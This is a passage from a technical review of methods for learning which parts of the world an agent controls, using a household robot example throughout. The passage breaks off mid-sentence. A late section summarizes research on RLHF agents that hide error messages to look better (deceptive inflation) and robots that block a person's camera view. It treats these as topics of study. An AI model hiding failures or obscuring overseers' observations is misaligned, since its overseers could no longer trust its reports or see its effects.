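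CEN outperformed the inverse model as an exploration bonus when each was combined with the episodic memory of *Never Give Up*. In an empty arena, the agent with inverse features stayed near walls and corners, while the agent with CEN features covered the floor more evenly. In *Clusters*, the agent with inverse features learned to place one box and then stopped improving, while the agent with CEN features quickly learned to move the boxes.

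### Scoring every object by itself

Seitzer and colleagues avoid the redundancy problem by computing their mutual-information measure of control for each object by itself. For object j in state s, this score, which they call causal action influence, is

C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s) = E_a[ D_KL( P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s) ) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. When the robot stands beside the box and picks among seven actions at random, the box has a 1/7 chance of moving. If the robot steps right, the box is certain to move, and the divergence is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. After any other action, the box is certain to stay, and the divergence is log₂(7/6), or 0.22 bits. The average over the seven actions is 0.59 bits. The robot's own displacement doesn't appear in the calculation, so it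 can't make the box redundant.

A neural network predicts a Gaussian distribution for the object's next position, given the state and an action. The method draws 64 random actions, measures how far each action's prediction diverges from the mixture of all 64 predictions, and averages the divergences. If the average exceeds a threshold, the method classifies the object as one the agent can influence in that state.

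The researchers checked these answers in a simulated task where an arm picks up an object. The best F1 score was 0.89. The simulator's record of contacts, which misses moments when the arm could have touched the object but did something else, scored 0.73. Reading influence from the attention weights of a transformer, a common type of neural network, scored 0.62. The correct answers came from a rule about how far the gripper could reach in one step, so the scores measure agreement with that rule.

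When the score for influence over the object was its only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. Adding the score to the task's own reward brought the arm to 60 per cent success four times faster than a standard learner. The divergences for individual actions can't be used to identify which action was responsible, since even doing nothing has a divergence of 0.22 bits, but choosing the action with the largest divergence made exploration roughly twice as efficient.

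All this required a fully observed world and the object's position as an input. Seitzer and colleagues also report that deep networks sometimes fail to learn how actions affect objects. Their score covers a single step, so if the arm knocks one cube into another, the second cube gets a score only if the collision happens within that step. They left influence between objects and influence over several steps to future work.

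### Later uses of the score

Later work has mostly used the score to train agents better. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) uses it to create extra training data. If the robot had no influence over the cabinet in two recorded steps, the method swaps the cabinet's behaviour between them, so that the learner doesn't come to expect the cabinet to be open whenever it reaches for the microwave. In a simulated kitchen with unfamiliar arrangements, this raised success at moving the kettle from 7 to 81 per cent and at opening the microwave from 1 to 75 per cent, but success with the light switch rose only from 0 to 1 per cent.

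The method assumes that objects hardly ever influence one another, which would corrupt the data in the household robot's room. One step after the press, the robot's next action has no influence on the lamp, so the method could replace the lamp's behaviour with a recording in which it stays dark. The learner would then be trained on a pressed button with an unlit lamp, a combination that never occurs. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept a small fraction of impossible transitions, but the fraction might be large in a house with many switches and pipes.

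*CAIMAN* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to a real four-legged robot. The robot learned in simulation to push a 5.5-kilogram box with its body, then did so in the laboratory without further training. An external motion-capture system tracked everything, and the score covered only the box. The researchers also gave the robot a simple geometric model of pushing. A version that instead learned the dynamics from scratch did poorly on open floor and failed when walls were in the way.

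### Nudging a robot and watching what moves

*Learning What Actions Change* (November 2026) introduces AFFECT, a method that works from video and doesn't need a list of objects. It is for robot world models that generate realistic video of what a robot's commands would cause. These models can show the arm moving correctly but get the outcome wrong, for example by showing a successful grasp when the gripper would have missed.

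The researchers let a robot play with objects on a table, added random noise to its commands and recorded the noise. They then trained the model so that its videos would respond to the noise as the real videos did. Let g_i be some measure of the noise, such as its sum over a short window, minus its expected value. Let φ_j be some measure of the video, O the real video and Ô the generated one. The added loss is

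L = Σ_ij ( E[ g_i · (φ_j(O) − φ_j(Ô)) ] / s_ij )²,

where s_ij is a fixed scale. If one extra unit of push moves a block 8 millimetres farther in reality but only 3 in the generated videos, the penalty is proportional to (8 − 3)². A model in which the block moves 13 millimetres gets the same penalty. An objective that only asks for recognizable actions would reward the exaggeration.

This is in effect a randomized experiment. The household robot tended to stop when the television brightened, so its actions carried information about the picture, but noise from a random-number generator is unrelated to the picture. Anything the noise doesn't affect therefore averages out, with no need for a no-op or for trying two actions from the same starting point.

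To test the models, the researchers ran several robot policies both in reality and inside the generated videos, and compared the success rates. On a Franka arm, AFFECT raised the correlation between the two from 0.47 to 0.79 for one model and from 0.43 to 0.58 for another. These figures come from only 12 episodes per policy checkpoint, but the correlation also rose for both models on a two-armed robot and in simulation. When a planner used the better of two simulated-arm models to choose among candidate actions, success rose from 60 to 68 per cent. Shuffling the noise records, so that each video had the wrong noise, made the generated videos worse than with no added loss. This is good evidence that the match between noise and outcome matters.

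It is less clear how much of the training signal comes from objects. The hand-picked video measures responded 1.6 to 2.2 times more strongly than chance in regions crossed by the arm, the cube or its shadow, but this result doesn't separate the cube from the arm. The loss also averages over scenes, so if the same nudge knocks a cup left in half of them and right in the other half, the two effects can cancel. Each window on the Franka arm lasted 1.2 seconds, so the loss covers a block that slides when pushed but not one that falls off the table two seconds later.

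### Following a chain

To find influence at the end of a longer chain, a method has to join the links. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, look for links between objects as well as between the agent and objects. Their baseline is a world in which an object is absent. Object i interacts with object j if

P(s′_j | s) ≠ P(s′_j | s with object i removed).

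The method trains a forward model that can make predictions with any object removed, then draws a graph of the interactions at every time step. If a path leads from an action to an object, the agent has exerted control over that object. The method uses these paths to choose which past attempts to learn from, because an attempt at moving a block is more instructive if the agent influenced where the block ended up. In some tasks, this filtering cut the experience needed by up to a factor of four.

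The method sometimes gets a link wrong. On test sets where half the cases were interactions, so that guessing would be wrong half the time, its error rate was 5 per cent for a simulated arm among blocks, 7 per cent in a simulated kitchen and 11 per cent in air hockey. If errors were independent, a 7 per cent error rate would leave a chain of three links fully correct about 80 per cent of the time, and a chain of ten less than half the time. Chuck and colleagues warn that errors can compound and propose limiting chains to a length of three, counting the action, which is long enough for the press, the button and the lamp.

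A path can also overstate control. Each object counts as influencing its own later state, so once the robot has pushed the box, there is a path to the box at every later step. The path remains even if the robot pushes the box back to where it started, which is where it would have been if the robot had never touched it.

Running a world model forward is another way to follow a chain, but *Most of the Way There* (2026) reports that errors in the positions and orientations of objects grow over long predictions, even when the model predicts the robot's motion accurately. *CausGround* (2026) instead builds chains of actions. It records what each action requires and changes, then links two actions if the effect of one satisfies a requirement of the other. This helps a robot plan, but *CausGround* finds effects by comparing the world before and after an action, so it could mistake a change that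 would have happened anyway for an effect. None of this work measures how accurately a method attributes an outcome at the end of a long chain.

### Influence on other agents

Some of the objects that influence passes through are themselves agents that make decisions. In *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) rewarded simulated agents for influencing each other, using the score of Seitzer and colleagues with another agent in place of the object. Teams trained this way generally earned more reward in games such as chasing prey together. The paper does not report whether the detected influence was real, and there is reason to doubt some of it. The formula conditions on one agent's own state rather than the whole state. If that leaves out the prey's position, an agent's turn to the left helps predict where its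 teammate will go simply because both are chasing the same prey.

A one-step score also can't detect influence on another agent's decisions. All the agents act at the same moment, so an action can push a teammate immediately but can't change the teammate's choice until the next step. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) measures the mutual information between an agent's recent actions and what it later observes of the other agent, which leaves time for a response. It rewards agents for being influenced as well as for influencing. But a shared cause could again produce this mutual information without any influence.

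An agent's influence on people is harder still to detect. Suppose the robot lights the lamp and its owner, who is trying to sleep, gets up and leaves the room. To attribute the empty bed to the robot, a method would need to predict what the owner would have done if the lamp had stayed off. Corcoll and colleagues could reset *Montezuma's Revenge* and try again, but a method can't do that with the owner, and the log may contain only a few such nights. None of the experiments described here tested whether a method could detect an agent's influence on a person.

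## Effects that arrive late

Suppose the household robot has a camera in the cellar, so that only the ten-step delay between the tap and the flood makes the flood hard to learn about. Whether a method can connect the two then depends on its training window, the time between the observations it compares.

### What fits in a window

A method that predicts the robot's first action from two observations at most nine steps apart cannot learn the link between the tap and the flood, because no pair of observations spans both events. More data or a larger network would not fix this.

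Longer windows make it harder to tell which action caused an effect, because later actions could also have caused it. Suppose the tap is closed and the pipe empty at the start, and the robot stays beside the tap with a one in seven chance of opening it at each step. Once open, the tap stays open. If the cellar is wet after ten steps, the robot's first action must have opened the tap. If it is wet after twenty, any of the first eleven actions could have done so. The probability that it was the first is then 17 per cent, barely more than the 14 per cent we would have assumed without looking in the cellar.

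| Steps between observations | Actions that could have caused a flood | Information in the cellar about the first action (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.05 |

The number of examples a learner needs to tell a weak dependence from chance is roughly inversely proportional to the mutual information, so the learner needs about 13 times as many at twenty steps as at ten. This fits Levine and colleagues' finding that AC-State's success rate fell when they lengthened its horizon without adding data.

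At exactly ten steps, the flood is the best evidence in view of the robot's first action, because it shows when the robot opened the tap. The tap's handle also stays turned, but the robot could have turned it at any of the ten steps, so the handle gives only about 0.05 bits of information about the first action.

Instead of stretching the window, the method could move it, predicting the action from the images taken nine and ten steps later. A change from dry to wet between them identifies the action exactly, and later actions don't interfere. But placing the window requires knowing the delay, and the window no longer captures the robot's own movement, which shows immediately.

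### Delays that the experimenters knew

*STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared the two placements. StarWM is a world model that uses attention to select which parts of an image to track. The attention learns from a one-step inverse loss and a contrastive loss that favours whatever stays similar from one frame to the next. A separate network reconstructs the rest of the image, but the model does not use it to predict the future.

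In the test, a geometric shape appears in front of random video frames and jumps to a new place at every step. The agent's actions change the object's shape, size and colour. The researchers delayed these changes by one, two or four steps. They trained the attention on either the usual adjacent frames or the later pair between which the change occurred. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 25 per cent for shape and 33 for size.

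| Added delay | Window | Attention on the object | Shape read correctly | Size read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | usual | 84.6 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 1 step | usual | 43.9 | 38.5 | 47.6 |
| 1 step | shifted | 82.4 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 2 steps | usual | 35.2 | 65.4 | 72.2 |
| 2 steps | shifted | 75.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 4 steps | usual | 35.7 | 44.8 | 50.4 |
| 4 steps | shifted | 72.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 |

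A mismatch of one step was enough to cause the damage, and longer delays were not clearly worse. This makes sense because once an effect falls outside the window, it hardly matters how far outside it is. The damage was also only partial, since probes could still decode the object's colour almost perfectly in every setting.

Shifting the window restored nearly everything, but the experimenters knew how far to shift it because they had set the delay themselves. They also used the same delay for every effect, whereas in the robot's room a lamp lights after one extra step and a cellar floods much later.

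Someone who did not know the delay might not notice the mistake. Zhang and colleagues chose not to report the inverse model's training accuracy, because the model can score well by memorizing which action went with which frame. Comparing several shifts by their accuracy on fresh data would be a better guide, at least when the delay is fixed.

### The ball and the pole

StarWM had similar trouble in two tasks with no added delay. In one, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball that hangs from it on a string. In the other, it pushes a cart to swing a pole upright. Each action moves the cup or cart directly, and the ball or pole then follows. It is therefore hard to infer an action from how the ball or pole moves in the same step, so the inverse loss does little to train the attention to track them.

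Zhang and colleagues got higher scores when they also trained the attention to predict the reward. The score on the ball task rose from 98 to 303 with random video frames in the background, and the score on the pole task rose from 308 to 771 with a continuous video. In the pole task, the attention settled on the cart and the pole, rather than near the ends of the track as it had without the reward signal. The ball task remained hard with video in the background, since the model scored 948 on it with no video.

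Reward is a poor substitute for the right time window when the aim is to find out what the agent affects. Reward also helped StarWM track a stationary target that the agent had to reach but could not move. And if the household robot's reward doesn't depend on the cellar, nothing in the reward signal would train the model to represent the flood.

### Effects that start small and grow

If the robot knocks a tall vase, the vase may still be nearly upright one step later. Unlike the flood, this effect begins within even the shortest window, but it is so small at first that it contributes little to the loss.

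*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with unstable modes, which are directions in which a small deviation keeps growing unless the agent corrects it. The paper proves that a standard way of training world models, which combines a forward loss with a Gaussian term like the one in LeWM, can discard every unstable mode.

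Two coordinates are enough to show how. With the numbers from one of their examples, let

u′ = 1.25u + a

s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a,

where a is the action. Left alone, u grows by a quarter at each step and s shrinks by 15 per cent. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, z = s/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of s in the data. Then

z′ = 0.85z + (0.6/σ)a.

A forward model can predict z perfectly without using u, so the forward loss is zero. If s has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, z has the standard Gaussian distribution that minimizes the other term. Both terms are then at their minimum, even though u is missing from z.

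No controller that receives only z can keep this system steady. If two copies of the system start with the same s but different values of u, the controller receives the same z from both and so takes the same actions. The gap between their values of u then grows to 87 times its original size in 20 steps.

The proof shows only that training can end up here. When Toso and colleagues simulated the example, the trained encoder estimated the unstable direction badly, and the controller failed. They had deliberately used data that varied much more in s than in u. They argue that real logs may well have the same imbalance, because a policy that avoids disaster rarely lets the system move far in an unstable direction.

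### Reconstructing a whole sequence of actions

Their remedy is endpoint inverse dynamics. A network D receives only the first and last latent states in a window of H steps, and has to reconstruct every action in between:

L = (1/H) Σ ‖D(z_t, z_{t+H})_i − a_{t+i}‖²,

where i runs from 0 to H − 1. Lamb and colleagues' loss, by contrast, asks only for the first action.

Toso and colleagues proved that the encoder keeps every direction the agent can reach within H steps, under these conditions:

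- The system is linear, and the encoder and D are linear apart from constant terms.
- From almost every starting state, the data include action sequences that vary freely, with no action determined by the others.
- The reconstruction is exact.

If the encoder discarded a reachable direction, two different action sequences from the same starting state would lead to the same final features. D would then give the same output for both, so it would be wrong about at least one.

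The length of the window matters here too. In the example with u and s, a single action can move the system only along the line on which s changes by 0.6 for each unit of u. If an encoder outputs only s, the action can still be recovered exactly, as (s′ − 0.85s)/0.6. So a one-step inverse loss can be zero even when the encoder omits u, the unstable coordinate. Two actions can move the system anywhere in the plane, and an encoder would have to keep u for both to be reconstructed exactly.

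But that encoder needs two outputs, because one number can't determine two independent actions. In general, H times the number of values in each action can't exceed the number of features or the number of state variables. For a robot arm with six motors and a ten-step window, both numbers would have to be at least 60. Exact reconstruction is therefore impossible for long windows in most systems.

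In their visual control tasks, Toso and colleagues used three-step sequences and tried to reduce the loss without requiring it to reach zero. They proved that as the window grows, the directions that actions can push furthest line up with the unstable ones. The theorem gives some reason to expect that imperfect reconstruction will favour the unstable directions. In the simulated example, imperfect reconstruction did lead a one-number encoder to the unstable direction, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

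They tested the loss on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), walking on two legs (Walker2D) and steering a point through a maze (PointMaze). The feedback controller in the table is derived from the learned model's behaviour near the target state. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and replans as it goes. Each result in the table comes from ten trials.

| Task and measure | Gaussian term | Endpoint inverse loss | True simulator |
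|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, success with feedback controller | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CartPole, success with planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Walker2D, distance walked with planner | 0.06 m | 9.15 m | 14.43 m |
| PointMaze, success with feedback controller | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| PointMaze, success with planner | 90% | 90% | 100% |

PointMaze has no unstable modes, so the small difference there fits the theory. The CartPole results are harder to interpret, because the planner should have failed as well if the encoder trained with the Gaussian term had completely lost the pole's unstable direction. Toso and colleagues conclude that the features still held enough information for replanning, but that the model represented small movements near the upright position too poorly for the feedback controller. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the new loss helps than that the old one discards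 unstable modes in practice.

The encoders received direct readings of positions and speeds along with the images. On CartPole, with a frozen, pretrained image encoder, removing the readings reduced success to zero with every controller. Needing these readings is a limitation for a household robot, which might have sensors in its own joints but none in a falling vase.

### Learning the delay from data

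An agent can try to estimate an unknown delay. *DECHRL* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this by learning a separate causal graph for each candidate delay, from one step up to a maximum τ_max. The agent uses its existing skills to bring about a possible cause, such as having wood, and records what changes afterwards. By comparing the graphs, it estimates the probability p_i(τ) that an effect on variable i takes τ steps to appear.

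These estimates go into a delay-aware version of empowerment. For variable S_i and a subgoal g, which might be "get wood", the agent computes

E_i = Σ_τ p_i(τ) · I(S_i at t+τ; g | state at t),

so it measures its influence at the times when the effect is likely to show. The agent receives credit for choosing subgoals with high values of E_i.

The tests used modified versions of two grid games, 2D-Minecraft and MiniGrid, in which the agent must gather materials and make tools in the right order. Delays had a maximum of four or eight steps and varied randomly around a different average for each effect. The researchers then compared the learned delays with the true ones in a task with five effects, at four levels of randomness. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was below 0.5 in 14 of the 20 cases. The highest divergence, 2.06, was for the step from owning a stone pickaxe to obtaining silver ore,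 when the delays were most random.

The agent performed well despite these errors, which suggests that it can tolerate a rough estimate, but an owner trying to work out which of the robot's actions caused a flood might need a more accurate one.

The computation required by the full method grows in proportion to the maximum delay, because each candidate delay needs its own process. A simplified version considers only every fourth delay, and Zhao and colleagues report that it still worked well with maximum delays of up to 30 steps. This version would have no entry for the flood's ten-step delay; its nearest entries would be for delays of eight and twelve steps.

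Three of the method's requirements would be hard to meet in a house. The agent must start with a list of meaningful variables rather than images, it must observe every relevant cause, and its effects can't depend on something that builds up over time. The last requirement rules out a cellar that floods only after enough water has run in.

CausalDreamer, which Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, introduced, handles random delays in continuous control. At each step, a network uses the latent state to assign weights w₁ to w_K to the last K actions, and the forward model receives their weighted average:

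ā = Σ w_k a_{t−k}.

The weights add up to one, and the model learns them as it learns to predict. On simulated control tasks, random delays reduced CausalDreamer's performance much less than that of the comparison methods. But the model can't link an effect to an action more than K steps back. It also uses one set of weights for the whole state, so it has no direct way to pair the robot's position with its latest action and the cellar with an action ten steps earlier.

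Sometimes the delay lies between the command and the movement. If a network delays or loses a command, the motors may carry out an older one, and a world model that relies on the list of commands will then link the change to the wrong action. In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the motors return a receipt with the next observation, identifying the action they applied. They tested fixed delays of one to three steps, random delays and lost commands. Under random delays, the receipts improved prediction and control for models trained on applied actions, but did not reliably help models trained on commands. The receipts show what the robot did and when, but they don't help with the flood, because no receipt links it to the action that caused it.

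### From steps to hours

The longest delay in these experiments was about 30 steps, which is half a minute for a robot that acts once a second and three seconds for one that acts ten times a second. A slow leak might take an hour to come through a ceiling, which is 3,600 steps at one per second. Food the robot leaves out of the refrigerator might take eight hours to spoil, or 28,800 steps at the same rate.

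Existing methods would need changes to handle delays that long. DECHRL would need 900 processes to cover an hour, even if it tried only every fourth delay. Sampling the horizon at random doesn't solve the problem either. With γ = 0.9, only about one sample in 34,000 is 100 or more steps ahead. Raising γ to 0.999 would put more than half of the samples beyond 600 steps, but at that distance hundreds of later actions could have caused the same change.

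Comparing images less often would help with some of this. If the robot compared one image per minute, an hour would be only 60 steps. Each step would contain 60 actions, so the robot would need a summary of what it had done in that minute, such as "opened the tap". DECHRL's subgoals work somewhat like this, but its designers chose the variables that define them. A robot that started from images would first have to learn that an open tap is worth recording, even though its effect would not appear for an hour.

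## Effects that are never observed

Suppose someone removes the camera from the cellar. The robot can still flood it, but the images of the room look the same whether the cellar is wet or dry. This is perceptual aliasing, which Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, describes as several states sharing one observation. Its consequences depend on whether the missing information turns up elsewhere in the record. There are three cases:

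- A single image doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling, but two images in a row do.
- The water in the cellar stays out of view until someone opens the door, and the camera in the room then sees the wet floor.
- If nobody opens the door and no sensor responds to the water, the flood never enters the record.

The guarantees for AC-State and its relatives cover none of these, because they assume that each observation identifies the endogenous state.

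### Histories that contain the answer

Wu, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Multi-Step Inverse Models for Representation Learning to Finite-Memory POMDPs*, replace that assumption with two weaker ones. Past decodability means the present observation, together with the last m observations and actions, determines the endogenous state. Future decodability means the observations and actions over the next n steps determine it. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) traces past decodability to a separate 2022 paper by Efroni and colleagues.

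An obvious way to use past decodability is to give the encoder the whole history. A network then predicts the action a_t from the encoded history up to time t and the encoded history up to time t+k. But the second history includes the images from just before and just after the action, so the best possible prediction is

P(a_t | o_1, …, o_{t+k}) = P(a_t | s_t, s_{t+1}).

The network can infer each action as it happens, store it, and retrieve it when needed. This is one-step prediction however large k is, and one-step prediction can merge places that a planner has to tell apart. Including past actions in the history makes the problem worse, because the history then contains a_t itself and the network can copy it without representing the state.

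Masked inverse kinematics (MIK) hides the steps in between. One encoder receives a short window ending at time t, and a second encoder receives a short window starting at t+k. If both kinds of decodability hold, the best prediction is

P(a_t | past window, future window) = P(a_t | s_t, s_{t+k}).

The future window determines the state at t+k, and once we know that state, the rest of the window adds no information about a_t. AC-State learns to predict the right-hand side, so Wu and colleagues could reuse Lamb and colleagues' proof. They conclude that MIK+A, the version that includes actions, recovers the endogenous state. Their result depends on that proof's other assumptions. It also has the gap that Levine and colleagues found, because it uses horizons only up to the diameter. The second encoder is needed only for training, so the robot doesn't need the future window when it acts.

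Wu and colleagues also considered forward jump, which uses two past windows, one ending at t and one at t+k. When k is no larger than m, the second window includes a_t and so reveals it, which means only longer gaps are useful. They constructed an environment, visible only at every fourth step, where those longer gaps provide no information about a_t, so forward jump can't learn the state there.

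### A ball behind curtains

These methods were tested on a ball that accelerates through a maze, using 500,000 overhead images for each version of the maze. A single image doesn't show the ball's velocity, and in some versions curtains hide parts of the maze. The table gives a probe's average errors as percentages, along with the loss for predicting actions in the maze without curtains.

| Input to the encoders | Position, no curtain | Velocity, no curtain | Position, three curtains | Velocity, three curtains | Action loss |
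|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 2.2 | 91.5 | 13.3 | 91.9 | 230.8 |
| All past images | 7.5 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
| All past images and actions | 22.9 | 15.2 | 22.4 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Forward jump, with actions | 2.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 123.7 |
| MIK+A | 1.7 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 99.6 |

The encoder with the lowest action loss estimated position worst, as the theory predicts. Someone who chose an encoder by its training loss would have picked that one. Its average error rose from 19 to 44 per cent when the largest gap was cut from fifteen steps to one, presumably because one action is easier to store than fifteen.

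MIK+A clearly outperformed the full-history methods here, but forward jump with actions performed almost as well as MIK+A, so that method's theoretical flaw may seldom matter in practice. In a first-person version of the maze, an encoder given all past images but no actions did about as well as MIK+A. Wu and colleagues also trained agents on existing logs of simulated walking and running, after masking part of every image. MIK+A outperformed the earlier methods in almost all of those tasks.

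Future decodability failed in one situation, when the ball hit a wall and lost all its speed. No later image showed how fast it had been going. Similarly, if someone pumps out the cellar and dries the floor before the door opens, the later images will be the same whether or not there was a flood.

### Water behind a door

MIK could in principle learn about the flood if the door opens soon enough that the future window shows the wet floor and the past window shows the robot at the tap. After training, the first encoder could infer the flood from the robot's recent history, before anyone opens the door.

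Timing is one obstacle, because Wu and colleagues trained on sequences of 64 steps, about a minute for a robot that acts once a second. If the owner opens the door the next morning, no training sequence will contain both the tap and the wet floor. The past window can also be too short if the robot closed the tap long ago. Demir points out that a fixed-length memory relies on the informative observation being recent, and instead lets the agent choose what to store, rewarding it for keeping rare observations, which might include an open tap. Reversibility is another obstacle, because the proof requires that the robot can drain the cellar as well as flood it.

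Even when past observations contain enough information, a model may fail to combine it. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) tested AI agents that saw handwritten digits one glimpse at a time. Models that recognized whole images well often failed to reconstruct them from glimpses, and none exceeded 30 per cent accuracy on strings of several digits.

### Two houses with the same record

In the third case, no method can succeed by learning from the record alone. Imagine two houses that look identical to the robot. In the first, the tap drains into the cellar, and in the second, it drains into a sewer. The argument has three premises:

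1. Under every policy that anyone tried while collecting data, each possible sequence of observations and actions is equally likely in both houses.
2. The method learns from that record and nothing else, apart from random numbers of its own.
3. After training, the features depend only on the robot's observations and actions.

The first two premises imply that the method is equally likely to produce any given encoder in either house. The third implies that a given encoder produces the same features from the same observations and actions. The method therefore lists the cellar as controllable with the same probability p in both houses. It is wrong with probability 1 − p in the first house and p in the second. These probabilities add up to one, so the method is wrong at least half the time in at least one house. A larger network or more data collected in the same way would not help.

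In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) proved that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs identifies only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. One of his examples is an electrical network with a capacitor and an inductor. If the network starts at rest, the current always equals the voltage, just as it would in a one-ohm resistor. Someone who measures only the current can't distinguish the network from the resistor, even though the voltage is charging the capacitor and creating magnetic flux in the inductor. Kalman also warned that input and output measurements may not reveal whether a system is stable.

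### What would break the argument

Another sensor would make the first premise false. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024), the learner has access to the hidden states during training and counts how often each state follows each action. A water gauge in the cellar could give the robot this access. After training, the robot could infer a flood from the open tap without the gauge, as long as nobody changed the plumbing.

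A person can also report effects that the agent doesn't observe. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) classify side effects by whether the agent observes them fully, partially or not at all. They point out that if someone else provides feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the side effect. If the owner scolds the robot after each flood, the robot can learn to leave the tap closed without ever seeing water. But the owner has to discover the flood first, and Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback can be late or biased.

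A deliberate test can also break the first premise by adding a policy that nobody had tried. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests computer-operating agents this way. After an agent tries to undo its mistakes, the screen may look right while something behind it is still different, so the researchers repeat the action that originally came next and check whether the result is the same. The household robot could open the tap and then the cellar door. But this test would flood the cellar in the first house, and no test will work if the water never affects anything the robot can observe. Tests also can't prove that nothing remains hidden. Edward Moore, whose work on finite-state machines Kalman compared with his own, showed that after any set of experiments on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could distinguish the two.

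Prior knowledge helps in two ways. A plumbing plan of this particular house makes the second premise false, because the plan differs between the two houses. General knowledge, such as the fact that most pipes like this one drain into cellars, is the same for both houses, so it can make the method's guess right more often but can't make it right in both. If 95 per cent of such pipes drain into cellars, a method that always lists the cellar is wrong in the other 5 per cent of cases.

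### Is it enough to represent what the robot perceives?

Corcoll and colleagues' method covers only observed effects. They defend this limit by pointing out that humans can't perceive every change either, yet can identify the effects that matter for their survival and joy.

This reply can be good for the robot's own task. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on what it observes and does, and the two houses would produce the same record under every policy. Every policy then earns the same expected reward in both houses, so the robot gains nothing by knowing where the pipe goes. If opening the tap saves it a little time, it should open the tap in either house.

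The owner's losses depend on the cellar itself. Saving that time leads to a flood in the first house but no loss in the second. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a similar example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians. This is optimal if the car's objective is to minimize travel time, and the splash may never affect its journey.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) supports this distinction. It proves that if an agent can choose optimally among goals about the true state of the world, it must know the underlying transition probabilities, even if every state looks the same to it. An agent could therefore need to know about the cellar to serve its owner well, but the two-houses argument shows that it can't learn about the cellar from its record alone.

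### When the robot sees more than its owner

In the examples so far, the robot couldn't see the water. If only the robot receives the gauge's readings, its features may represent the flood perfectly while its owner doesn't know about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare recordings of an agent's behaviour and the agent learns to produce what they prefer. The agent sees the full state, but the people see only part of it.

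In one of their examples, an agent installs software and its user reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the user sees no message and doesn't suspect this enough, training rewards the agent for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues prove that when standard training leads to a suboptimal policy that the true optimum can't match in the people's eyes, the policy has at least one of two faults:

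- Deceptive inflation: it looks better than the best policy partly because it makes people overestimate the results more.
- Overjustification: it sacrifices real performance to stop people from underestimating the results.

A robot that closed the door to a flooded cellar could be an example of the first, and one that neglected its chores to keep showing its owner a dry cellar could be an example of the second.

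Modelling what people can see sometimes helps. Lang and colleagues tested this in two small simulated examples, with four settings in total. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that accounted for people's limited view found it in three settings, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth setting, different goals would have led people to give the same feedback, and Lang and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can resolve such an ambiguity without further assumptions. This resembles the two-houses argument, except that the ambiguity is about human preferences rather than plumbing.

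### When the robot covers the camera

Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on the agent's actions. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues drop that assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). They call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the person a more informative observation. If the robot can hang a coat on either of two hooks, and the only difference is that on one of them the coat would cover the lens, choosing that hook is interference.

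A robot that interferes may still share its owner's goals. Emmons and colleagues prove that even an assistant with the same goals as a person may sometimes need to interfere, for example to signal something only it knows. They also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can still form calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. Suppose the robot covers the lens one day in ten, and breaks something on half of those days but on only one in a hundred of the others. An owner who knows this and sees a black picture should put the chance of breakage at 50 per cent. An owner who assumes the camera is faulty would put it at about 6 per cent, the average over all days.

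Covering the lens also causes problems for methods that learn controllable features. Every pixel changes, including those that showed the television, so a method that works with pixels, such as Corcoll and colleagues', would attribute the whole change to the robot. The robot does control the picture, but it would be wrong to conclude that it controls the television. While the lens is covered, the images are the same whether or not the robot breaks the vase. A second camera that the robot can't reach would show whether the vase broke.

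## Features mistaken for controlled ones

A method can also report control where there is none. This can happen because of how the agent behaved while it recorded the data.

Suppose the household robot does nothing whenever the television shows an advertisement, which is a quarter of the time, and otherwise picks one of its seven actions at random. On open floor, where pressing, turning and doing nothing look the same, a one-step inverse model that receives only the robot's position has an average loss of at least 0.76 bits. If the encoder also supplies the television picture, the model can correctly predict that the robot did nothing during every advertisement, and the loss can fall to 0.51 bits. Training therefore rewards the encoder for representing the television, which the robot cannot affect.

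### How the policy gets into the features

Let s and e be the endogenous and exogenous states before the action, s′ and e′ the states after it, and π(a | s, e) the behaviour policy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of action a given both images is proportional to

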